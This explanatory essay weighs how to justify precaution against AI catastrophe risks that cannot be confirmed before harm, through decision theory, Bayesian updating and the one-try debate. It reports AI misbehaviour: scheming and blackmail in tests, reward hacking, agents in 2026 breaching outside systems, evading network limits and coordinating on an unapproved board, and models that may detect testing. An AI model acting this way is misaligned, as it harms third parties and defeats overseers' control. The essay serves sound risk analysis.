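# Justifying precaution about AI risks that cannot be confirmed before harm occurs

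## The decision when proof would come too late

Precaution means giving something up now to avoid a harm that may never come. People usually justify it by pointing to past experience of the same harm or a smaller version of it. Some claims about advanced artificial intelligence lack that support, especially the claim that a system more capable than people could permanently escape their control. It may be impossible to confirm such a claim before the disaster happens.

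In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (TIME, 3 October 2026), Geoffrey Irving argues that people have to act without waiting for proof. Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and calls for a pause in AI development now. He doesn't claim the number is precise. He uses it to convey that several of the most basic disputes about AI's future remain open, and he expects nobody to settle them until it is too late to change course.

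The 50% estimate is separate from Irving's claim that no one will settle the question in time. Someone who puts the chance at 2% can accept that claim, and someone who puts it at 50% might think a few good experiments next year would settle the question. An open dispute also doesn't make the odds even, since people can disagree for decades about something very improbable. The claim about timing is the more interesting half of the argument because, if true, it applies to optimists too.

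Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. A system is misaligned, with or without malice, if it pursues different aims from the ones its developers meant to give it. In an interview that Tom Reed recorded on 29 June 2026 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said misalignment can lead to disaster through ordinary planning, because a system that plans well sets itself intermediate goals, and gathering power and staying in operation help with almost any final goal. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he thinks four skills would be enough to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding thoughts from people, and coordinating with other AI agents.

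A catastrophe hypothesis is the claim that a given AI system, if built or deployed, will cause irreversible harm on a very large scale. Harm is irreversible if no later decision can undo it. A catastrophe hypothesis is untestable before harm if no observation available beforehand would decisively confirm or refute it. Testability is a matter of degree. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* places AI risks on a spectrum from those present today to those yet to appear. Developers already have safeguards against people who want a model's help with biological weapons, so AISI can test those safeguards by trying to break them. Loss of control is further along the spectrum, and experts disagree widely about whether it is plausible. When AISI began its research on loss of control, no developer had defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate some in order to attack them.

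### Three ways for confirmation to come late

A new drug's side effects are also unknown in advance, but researchers can test for them. They give the drug to a small group of volunteers, raise the dose in steps, compare the volunteers with people on a placebo, and stop if the harm looks serious. This is a tolerable way to find out because a trial can injure only the people in it, not everyone who would have taken the drug.

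That option is unavailable when the only decisive test is the dangerous act itself. To learn for certain whether a superintelligent system stays under human control, someone has to run one in conditions where it could escape. A limited release is the obvious equivalent of a small dose, but it contains the harm only if the system can't get past the limits, and that is uncertain.

Irving contrasts this with the way developers improve a model's capabilities. A mistake there produces a weak model, someone notices, and the team tries again. A mistake in aligning a model strong enough to take over may leave nobody in a position to try again. In the 80,000 Hours interview he supposed, for illustration, that each kind of mistake happens 20% of the time with superintelligent models. A developer building five models would then expect one to be too weak, which is annoying. If the alignment failures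 are independent, the chance of getting through all five without a takeover is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Assuming independence may overstate the danger, since one sound method might work for all five. Researchers dispute whether developers get exactly one try; Irving claims only that they cannot count on more.

Confirmation can also come late even when early signs are plentiful, because the signs fit both views. In a drug trial, a placebo group prevents this, since the treated group should have more rashes than the placebo group only if the drug causes them. Current AI models mostly behave well, but we would see this both if good behaviour carries over as models grow more capable and if it lasts only as long as people can check the work. Irving expects some kind of shift as models pass human level, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point.

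By his account, Irving already held this view around 2018 or 2019, when he and Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, sketched their disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as it scaled up. Irving doubts this partly because of his experience training models. DeepMind's Sparrow, a model from about 2022, had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but after his team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. He also gives the example of a Go program that trains only against one weak opponent. It learns to exploit that opponent, picks up bad habits, and then loses badly to a strong player. Human supervisors of a superintelligent system would be the weak opponent. Nobody knows whether alignment is a security problem or a search for training that settles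 into good behaviour. In an October 2025 keynote, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving named these possibilities "Adversaria" and "Basinland".

A probability in this debate is a degree of belief, because there are no past superintelligences to count. The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering some piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio determines how much the evidence changes the belief. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 changes the odds to 3 to 9, a posterior of 25%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the belief at 10%, however much of it there is. Irving does not think the ratio for today's evidence is exactly 1. He takes a little comfort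 from current models, though less than most people at the AI companies do. He counts it against these models that developers have tried hard to eliminate reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it, and still find it in deployed models.

Some readers will object to putting numbers on such beliefs. A commenter on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a 2% chance of superintelligence within a decade unfalsifiable because, if nothing happens, the person who gave 2% and the person who gave 60% can both maintain that they were right. Neither forecast would be refuted, but evidence can still gradually favour one over the other. A decade without superintelligence was 98% likely on the first forecast and 40% likely on the second, so it favours the first by a factor of about 2.5. The objection is stronger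 against forecasts of extinction, since no one would be left to compare the forecasters if it happened.

Finally, a clear sign may come too late to respond. When doctors discover a side effect of a drug already on sale, the regulator can withdraw it and patients can stop taking it, which for most drugs is quick enough to prevent most of the harm. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, though he says it could take ten or twenty and hopes it does. He also suspects that people will still be arguing about the timing a week before someone trains such a system. The responses he has in mind take longer than a week: pausing for some months, switching to training methods that may be two to ten times slower, or negotiating a treaty with inspections. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that when harm cascades through a system,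 an early intervention based on limited information could prevent it, while a later, better-informed one may no longer work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, doubts that the science needed to guarantee reliable AI systems will arrive in time, given the economic pressure. His fallback is to control the systems and limit the damage, according to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, which reports on his interview with the Guardian.

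Irving's hypothesis has all three problems, and each needs a different remedy. When the dangerous act is the only decisive test, people need a substitute for it, such as a small experiment that reproduces an expected obstacle, or a mathematical model. (Resolution, the organisation Irving co-founded after AISI, works on both.) When the signs fit both views, collecting more of them is close to useless, and someone has to find an experiment whose result the two sides predict differently. When the warning may be short, agreeing beforehand on what to do matters more than better detection.

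### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge made a more general version of Irving's complaint in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling (2018) quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The obstacles are largely political. As *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains, once a technology is widely used, more people and firms have an interest in keeping it. Recent work has applied the dilemma to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for example, couples it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

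People have managed to control some technologies despite Collingridge's dilemma, which in its strongest form implies that no technology can be controlled. The UCLA article gives the example of cars, which people began cleaning up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most strongly, but the article counts it as a success of risk management. Engineers built in several layers of protection, a small number of competent organisations ran the plants, and operators learned about larger failures from smaller ones. Even after Chernobyl, with roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected from later cancers, the rest of the world could study the accident and carry on.

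The article says, though, that regulating late and then catching up works only where nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly. Under a catastrophe hypothesis, that condition is not met. Change at Collingridge's late stage is expensive and slow, whereas in Irving's case there may be no late stage.

Collingridge's own remedy therefore fits this case awkwardly. Genus and Stirling stress that he wanted decisions that people can correct: small steps, several options kept open, and low costs of fixing mistakes. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and the largest AI training runs have at least the last two. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Where it fails, he advised avoiding decisions that people cannot take incrementally. For a suspected catastrophe, that is a reason to hold off, and to break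 the decision into smaller ones wherever possible. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two other approaches, flexible regulation that adapts as understanding grows and an early attempt to predict the futures a technology might bring. Flexible regulation does little against a harm that arrives all at once. Prediction does better, but someone has to decide how far to trust the predictions.

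### The worked example

In this invented example, a developer has finished a new AI system and must decide whether to deploy it. The system is either safe or catastrophic, and nobody can tell which beforehand. The values below are in arbitrary units, and the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not as estimates.

| | The system is safe | The system is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +10 | −1,000 |
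| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 |

Waiting has a price as well: each period of delay costs 2.

The standard way to compare the rows is by expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. At Irving's 50%, deploying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −495, which is worse than the 0 for not deploying. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand, the expected value is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about +9, and deploying is better. The hypothesis is equally untestable in both cases, so the developer cannot decide whether to deploy from its untestability alone.

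In the bottom row, a developer who never deploys gets 0 in either column, and so never finds out which column was the true one. Precaution that averted a disaster looks the same as precaution that gave up a benefit of 10. Defenders of a pause can therefore never disprove critics' claim that it was for nothing.

The choice between the rows depends on three questions. The first is how probable the harm is. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance is enough to justify caution, and stresses that a credible chance of something happening is different from a prediction that it will. That 1% is the chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving, which is different from a 1% chance of landing in the right-hand column. (Some precautionary principles, which are rules for acting before a threat is scientifically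 established, try to do without such numbers.) The second question is how much harm each mistake would do: deploying a catastrophic system, or withholding a safe one. Irving concedes that withholding a safe system would be a real loss, since stronger models would do more things better and more cheaply, though he thinks society could go on learning to use the existing ones for years. The third question is what delay would change. Waiting carries a loss of 2, and it helps only if people know more or can do more at the end of it than at the start.

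## What can be learned before the harm

Whether people know more after a delay depends on the evidence they can get before any harm occurs. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves it there.

Many people find it reassuring that weaker systems have behaved well for years. How much this record should lower the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely the record would be if the catastrophe hypothesis were true. Suppose the record was certain to occur if the new system is safe, and two people both start with a 5% probability of catastrophe. One thinks that dangerous systems would very likely have behaved well so far, with a probability of 95%, so she multiplies the odds by 0.95 and ends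 at 4.8%. The other thinks that dangerous systems would probably have misbehaved by now, so he gives the same record a probability of 30% and ends at about 1.6%.

An incident can raise the estimate. If it was 90% likely under the hypothesis and 60% likely under the rival view, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the 5% estimate rises to 7.3%. All these figures are invented.

| Observation | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability on the rival view | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
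|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, if danger would rarely show early | 95% | 100% | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| Good behaviour, if danger would usually show early | 30% | 100% | 0.30 | 1.6% |
| An incident | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |

The 95% covers the whole record, so applying it again for each year would be a mistake. Multiplying by 0.95 ten times would lower the estimate from 5% to about 3.1%, which is right only if a dangerous system has a new 5% chance of exposing itself each year. If such a system behaves well for as long as it is weak, a second year of good behavior adds no new evidence. For the same reason, millions of friendly conversations should not be counted as independent tests.

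Bayes' rule also rules out counting only the evidence one likes. Using the figures for the incident, the probability of a period without one is 10% under the hypothesis and 40% under the rival view, so such a period should lower the 5% estimate to about 1.3%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident therefore has to lower it when no incident comes. The possible rise and fall, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out exactly.

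Much of the argument about early evidence is about whether good behaviour by weak systems belongs in the first or second row of the table.

### The argument that there is only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put it firmly in the first row. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, and Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can test alignment methods only on AI systems too weak to kill them, but the methods have to work on systems strong enough to do so.

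The argument holds only if such strong systems are possible and would be dangerous if something went wrong. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defends both assumptions, arguing that AI progress has no natural stopping point at human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It cites the board game Go as an example of how briefly AI may stay near human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

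If that is right, there is a time before AI can kill everyone or resist having its goals changed, and a time after, which Yudkowsky and Soares call Before and After. Engineers can learn from failures Before because they survive them, but After, a superintelligence must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ideas engineers could test only Before "need to work after the gap, on the first try". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this passage and disputes it.

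The next premise is that the gap changes how an AI would behave. The discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces an analogy from the book's online supplement. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, and he has never had the option of ordering the army to intimidate parliament. A weak AI likewise has no realistic option of taking over, so its good behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do if it had one.

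Researchers could build a simulation in which an AI believes that it can take over, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might help, but researchers would need a theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the simulated temptation resembles the real one. Nobody can check that theory against an AI that really can take over until one exists. The AI's mind may also change as it becomes more capable, or it may build successors whose minds work differently.

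Yudkowsky and Soares's last premise, taken from engineering, is that people's theories of how a complicated system will work in a new environment often fail the first time. Designers of space probes sometimes succeed, with well-tested theories and robust tools, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers have neither. They conclude that nobody should push ahead.

The premises about testing are better supported than the conclusion that disaster is nearly certain. They give good reason to think that the last step will go untested, but they do not show how likely it is to fail. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* makes a similar point through a dialogue between two invented characters. Doomimir says that nearly all AIs that seem aligned while weak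 will want to kill people once they are strong. Simplicia agrees that the risk is real but asks why he is so sure it is high. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, works because models often generalise correctly from their training to new cases, even though a vast number of other behaviours would have fitted the training equally well.

A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers the book's central thesis unproven for a related reason. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The reviewer doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle any of these questions.

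### The charge of unfalsifiability

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an obvious stake in the dispute. Their essay opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They argue that a prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory that has passed tests elsewhere. They don't demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems.

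Barnett and colleagues find the behavior of earlier systems reassuring. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving it new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its aims because its developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could raise the same doubt about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

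The cookie example works because many people have brought food to their offices, and almost none of them were murderers. We have no such record for AI systems that could take over. The example therefore gives us good reason to assign a low prior probability to a plot by today's chatbots, but weaker reason to dismiss a danger that depends on opportunities AI systems don't have yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models. Their book's online appendix lists blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, models choosing to let a person die in a constructed scenario, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts by Grok, flattery by ChatGPT, and chatbots driving users into delusion. They say these cases fit a theory of "alien drives" much better than the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues say the list fits human drives best, since people blackmail,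 cheat and flatter too.

Both can be right, because they compare different pairs of theories. Suppose a list like this was 60% likely if models have alien drives, 80% likely if they have human-like drives, and 20% likely if making them nice is easy. The list would then favour alien drives over the theory that niceness is easy by 3 to 1, and human-like drives over alien ones by 4 to 3.

But human-like drives would not make a powerful AI safe. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay would expect a high risk of disaster if one human became superintelligent, because that person would want things that others do not. S.K. makes the same objection in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, and also disputes that the drives are all human, citing several models' unexplained fixation on spirals. Barnett and colleagues stress that the bad episodes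 are rare. They add that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares appear to be, should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to those humans.

Another disagreement is about training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which selected people for reproduction and unpredictably produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is the wrong comparison. They argue that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains very little of what is in a brain, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter in the network. They think gradient descent is closer to how a brain learns. For example, children who grow up in a culture that condemns lending at interest reliably come to condemn it too. A commenter on the forum objects that developers can adjust those parameters only through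 a simple scoring rule, which they often choose by guesswork. People can at least run experiments on this question by training models towards a target and seeing what the models end up pursuing.

### Whether gradual progress closes the gap

The part of the essay that matters most for precaution is its argument against a sharp line between Before and After. Most technologies develop in steps, and engineers made cars and planes safer by putting successive versions into use and fixing what went wrong. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to develop in steps too, with a long middle stage. They compare AIs at that stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. Such AIs could resist control in some circumstances but not others, so people would see problems and correct them. Barnett and colleagues say this has already worked with OpenAI's models,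 which became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, observed the problems and patched them.

Defenders of the one-try argument reply that a gradual approach still ends at a point nobody has tested. One commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes failures you can learn from and failures that kill the observer. Even if the transition between them is gradual, methods developed on the first kind must still work when the second kind is possible.

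*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* develops this reply with examples from outside AI. A company can try many designs for a running shoe but may get only one chance to succeed as a business. France learned from the First World War and spent years building the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts. When Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940, the invasion was gradual in that battalions crossed one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between crossings.

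Its example of the Viking 1 lander shows how patching can fail. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair a probe on Mars in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help maintain its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, and NASA lost it permanently. Six years of successful operation had not protected the lander from an error that disabled the means of correcting errors. An AI that interferes with its own monitoring or retraining would be a failure of this kind.

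These cases show that many small successes can precede a single irrecoverable failure. They were selected for the essay because they ended badly, so they don't show how often this happens. By contrast, Viking 1 landed successfully on Mars, although nobody could have rehearsed the full landing.

S.K. applies the reply to today's models. No known model can survive without people or take over, so even a model that wanted power would gain nothing from trying. S.K. therefore considers the absence of plots about equally likely whether or not later models will be dangerous. S.K. also doubts that repeated improvement would reveal the problem in time, citing AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its agents version by version. One intermediate version becomes misaligned unnoticed because researchers can no longer read its reasoning. The story describes one way that repeated improvement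 could fail, but it is not evidence that it will.

An alignment researcher in the LessWrong discussion gives the best answer to the Bob example. The researcher argues that there will be many Bobs, and that they will move beyond the mock town to do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, then perhaps of a real mayor. For disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while doing nothing else perfectly. A model would also have to want nothing except a takeover, care about later models as if they were itself, and wait several generations for them to act. The researcher thinks it much more likely that the tendency to act covertly would grow over time and cause visible failures of increasing size, which would give people many chances to prevent a disaster.

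Others in the discussion answer that a capable system would see that revealing itself early is a bad plan. One adds that a system that expects stronger rivals to replace it might still attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, because it will never get a better chance, and that this would give people a warning. Another points out that people can improve their monitoring after each failure it misses, but the decisive test of the final version still comes only when an AI can really take over. Success at one scale also doesn't always last, since models often look good when developers optimise them lightly for some measure and then start exploiting the measure when developers push harder.

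So the researcher expects dangerous systems to produce visible failures, which makes a clean record informative, as in the 30% row of the table. A clean record is little evidence of safety for anyone who expects dangerous systems to wait. The reply is correct that success on weak systems does not test the last step, but such success can still be evidence about it. That evidence is stronger if whatever would go wrong at the last step would probably leave traces earlier.

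### Late evidence and moving predictions

A claim may have to wait for confirmation because of how the world works. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, so nobody can say whether it will, but its chance of surviving an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Defenders of the one-try argument sometimes use this kind of case to explain why they forecast the outcome confidently but say little about how it will come about.

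A prediction that can't be confirmed until the event happens may still rest on premises that can be tested earlier. Physicists trust a forecast about one atom's decay because they have tested the law of decay on many other atoms. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where it should appear next month. Researchers can test parts of the one-try argument early too, by checking whether training produces the intended aims, whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching, and whether methods that work on small models fail on larger ones.

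In their essay, Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of revising their theory after every result. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about alignment long before chatbots existed, but according to the essay, they predicted neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way. When friendly models arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for such models. The essay leaves open whether they reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to be wrong.

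Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with such a revision. Suppose someone gives the catastrophe hypothesis a 5% probability, split equally between two versions. Years of good behaviour had a 30% chance under the "early signs" version and a 95% chance under the "no signs" version. After those years, the "early signs" version falls to about 0.8% and the "no signs" version to about 2.4%, for a total of 3.2%. Someone who now says that the theory was always the "no signs" version, and reports 4.8%, has given that version the probability that the "early signs" version lost. It is fine to change one's mind about which version is right, as long as the total falls too.

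Optimists can make the same mistake. If they treat each serious failure as an ordinary fault that the next version will fix, no failure short of disaster can count against their view. Both sides can guard against this by saying beforehand what would change their minds. In the LessWrong discussion, the alignment researcher asked what evidence from current AIs would change people's minds. One participant said that either near-zero failure rates on safety tests of present models or a complete explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, works inside would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view. Another warned that if developers try to reduce failure rates to zero, a falling rate will look like progress even if the worst problem remains.

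A successful prediction is also evidence for one side only if the other side would not have made it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that Yudkowsky and MIRI deserve little credit for foreseeing reward hacking, because researchers had documented it before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers trained an AI to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but forgot to penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. By the 2000s any informed person would have expected more reward hacking, so its appearance in language models was about as likely under rival theories as under MIRI's (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

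Sceptics sometimes infer too much from the absence of warning signs. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves at an accelerating rate, and that this should make us more sceptical about near-term catastrophe. The absence of these signs is some evidence against the hypothesis, because the hypothesis makes them more likely. But for most of those sixty years computers were far too weak for either side to expect the signs, so their absence then is almost no evidence. Their absence in recent years is stronger evidence, though El Louadi's record stops in November 2025.

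### Does Popper's criterion apply to decisions?

The word "unfalsifiable" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He meant this to separate science from other kinds of claim, not true claims from false ones.

By that standard, a catastrophe hypothesis about a particular system is falsifiable, because running the system could prove it wrong. But running the system also risks causing the catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues are right to say only that the theory is *functionally* unfalsifiable, because the observations that people can safely make could not disprove it.

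A developer still has to decide whether to deploy. Calling a hypothesis unscientific does not establish how probable it is, and leaving it out of the calculation amounts to giving it a probability of zero. In the worked example, the hypothesis still has a probability of 1.6% after the more informative good record, so deploying has an expected value of 0.984 × 10 − 0.016 × 1,000, or about −6. The developer should therefore not deploy, whether or not the hypothesis counts as science.

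Commenters on the forum copy of the essay make the related complaint that structural arguments are evidence too. They say that if a danger would appear only in very capable systems, the fact that nobody has observed it is not a good objection. That is fair, but each step in such an argument can be wrong, and without tests people have fewer chances to find the mistake. An untested argument can justify a probability above zero without justifying one near 100%.

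In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper advised people to prefer the best-tested theory when deciding how to act. Barnett and colleagues could fairly cite this advice, since gradual improvement has a long record with cars, planes and electricity. But in all those tests, the engineers or their colleagues survived the failures. The record is strong evidence that trial and error works when people can try again, a condition that Yudkowsky and Soares say will not hold.

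People still have a practical reason to be strict about untestable claims. Anyone can invent one, and if each were enough to stop a technology, people could build nothing. But rejecting every untestable claim would also rule out claims about real dangers that give no warning. A low prior probability keeps invented claims from dominating decisions, and people need a way to set it that doesn't depend on how frightening the claim is.

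A flexible theory usually loses out when the evidence comes in, so lowering its prior for being flexible would penalise it twice. If there are four possible results, a flexible theory might give each of them 25%, while a precise one gives 90% to one result and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three. The favoured result would support the precise theory by 3.6 to 1, and any of the others would support the flexible theory by 7.5 to 1.

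A broad claim can deserve a higher prior than a narrow one. "AI causes a catastrophe somehow" is at least as probable as "AI causes a catastrophe by designing a virus", because the first claim includes the second. But the broad claim is harder to test, and its defenders can't treat the vividness or confirmed details of one scenario as support for all the others. Flexibility is a good reason to lower an estimate when someone has used it to avoid lowering that estimate after earlier results counted against the claim.

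### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developers had meant to keep these agents isolated, but METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that hundreds of them had joined the attack and that agents had communicated through an unapproved message board. Anthropic reported that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got round network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

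The incidents count against the strongest form of "no evidence before harm", the claim that nothing alarming would be visible until it was too late. Agents acted outside their limits, people found out, the damage was recoverable, and developers paused some of their work. The earlier calculation also relied on a clean record, which no one can now claim, and El Louadi's description of models without strategic behaviour looks dated.

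People who expect catastrophe can read the incidents as confirmation. Developers had strong commercial reasons to keep these agents within bounds, yet failed with systems much weaker than a superintelligence. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. If monitoring can miss hundreds of agents working together, it seems unwise to rely on it against systems better at hiding.

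Optimists can read these incidents as the visible failures they had predicted. The agents misbehaved clumsily, at a stage when people could investigate and make changes, rather than waiting for a chance to take over. Many of them were also in evaluations that asked them to attack computer systems, so attacking the wrong target was less surprising than it would have been for an ordinary assistant. METR judged that the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. That looks like reward hacking, which Barnett and colleagues had named among the most plausible future risks because it already had precedents.

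The invented figures of 90% and 60% describe this situation reasonably well. Incidents of this kind were likely if the catastrophe hypothesis is true, but anyone who expects imperfect engineering and gradual correction should have expected some too. Raising the probability of the catastrophe hypothesis from 5% to 7.3% is a real change, but a much smaller one than the alarm over the incidents would suggest. Someone who thought the incidents were only 10% likely under the rival view would have to raise it from 5% to about 32%. The disagreement is therefore partly about what optimists should have expected in the summer of 2026, and few of them had written down a number.

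The incidents also support the "early signs" version of the hypothesis, on which dangerous tendencies show while people can still respond. They are little evidence for or against the "no signs" version, because it concerns agents that would not reveal themselves by mistake. Someone could reasonably become more worried about misalignment in general and also more hopeful that people will notice it.

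Agents' behaviour after developers fix these faults should be more informative than the incidents were. If correction works, later agents should overstep less often even as developers give them more freedom, including when the agents have good reason to think nobody is watching. If the agents merely learn what gets them caught, failures should fall in the tests they recognise and continue elsewhere. The overall failure rate could fall in either case, so researchers need tests that the agents cannot distinguish from real use. S.K. thinks the leading models can probably already tell when someone is testing them.

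## Where the starting probability comes from

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the invented figure for the incidents of 2026, raises a prior from 0.1% to 0.15%, from 5% to 7.3%, or from 25% to 33%. People who interpret the incidents the same way can therefore still disagree about as much as they did before. Until better evidence arrives, the argument depends mostly on the prior. People estimate the prior by counting similar cases, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, reasoning from a theory, or asking experts and forecasters.

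### Counting similar cases

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from how often similar drivers have crashed. The similar drivers are a reference class, and their crash rate is the base rate. The insurer then adjusts this rate for anything unusual about the driver. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is still accurate enough for selling insurance.

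There is no record of past superintelligences, so people estimate the starting probability from a reference class of other events. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that technology would destroy civilisation through nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, or global warming, none of which has come true so far. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not happened yet, puts the chance of the event on the next occasion at 1/(n + 2) after n occasions without it. Four failed predictions give 1/6, or about 17%. If every major new technology counts as an occasion, and there have been a thousand, the chance is about 0.1%. The estimate depends on which class is used, and more careful counting cannot settle which is right.

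The list of failed predictions is also flawed because nobody would be left to compile it if one of them had come true in full. Palladium's article accepts that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning, regardless of the pattern of past failures.

People who worry about AI often choose a different reference class, less intelligent species that encountered a more intelligent one. Humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls a version of this comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. People can also steer much of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

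Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argues that even seemingly unique events belong to some class. For example, a forecaster could treat Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. The forecaster can estimate a probability from each class and check whether the estimates roughly agree. For AI risks they don't, so the starting probability depends almost entirely on which class the forecaster chooses.

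### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report while working at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. He broke the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
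| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
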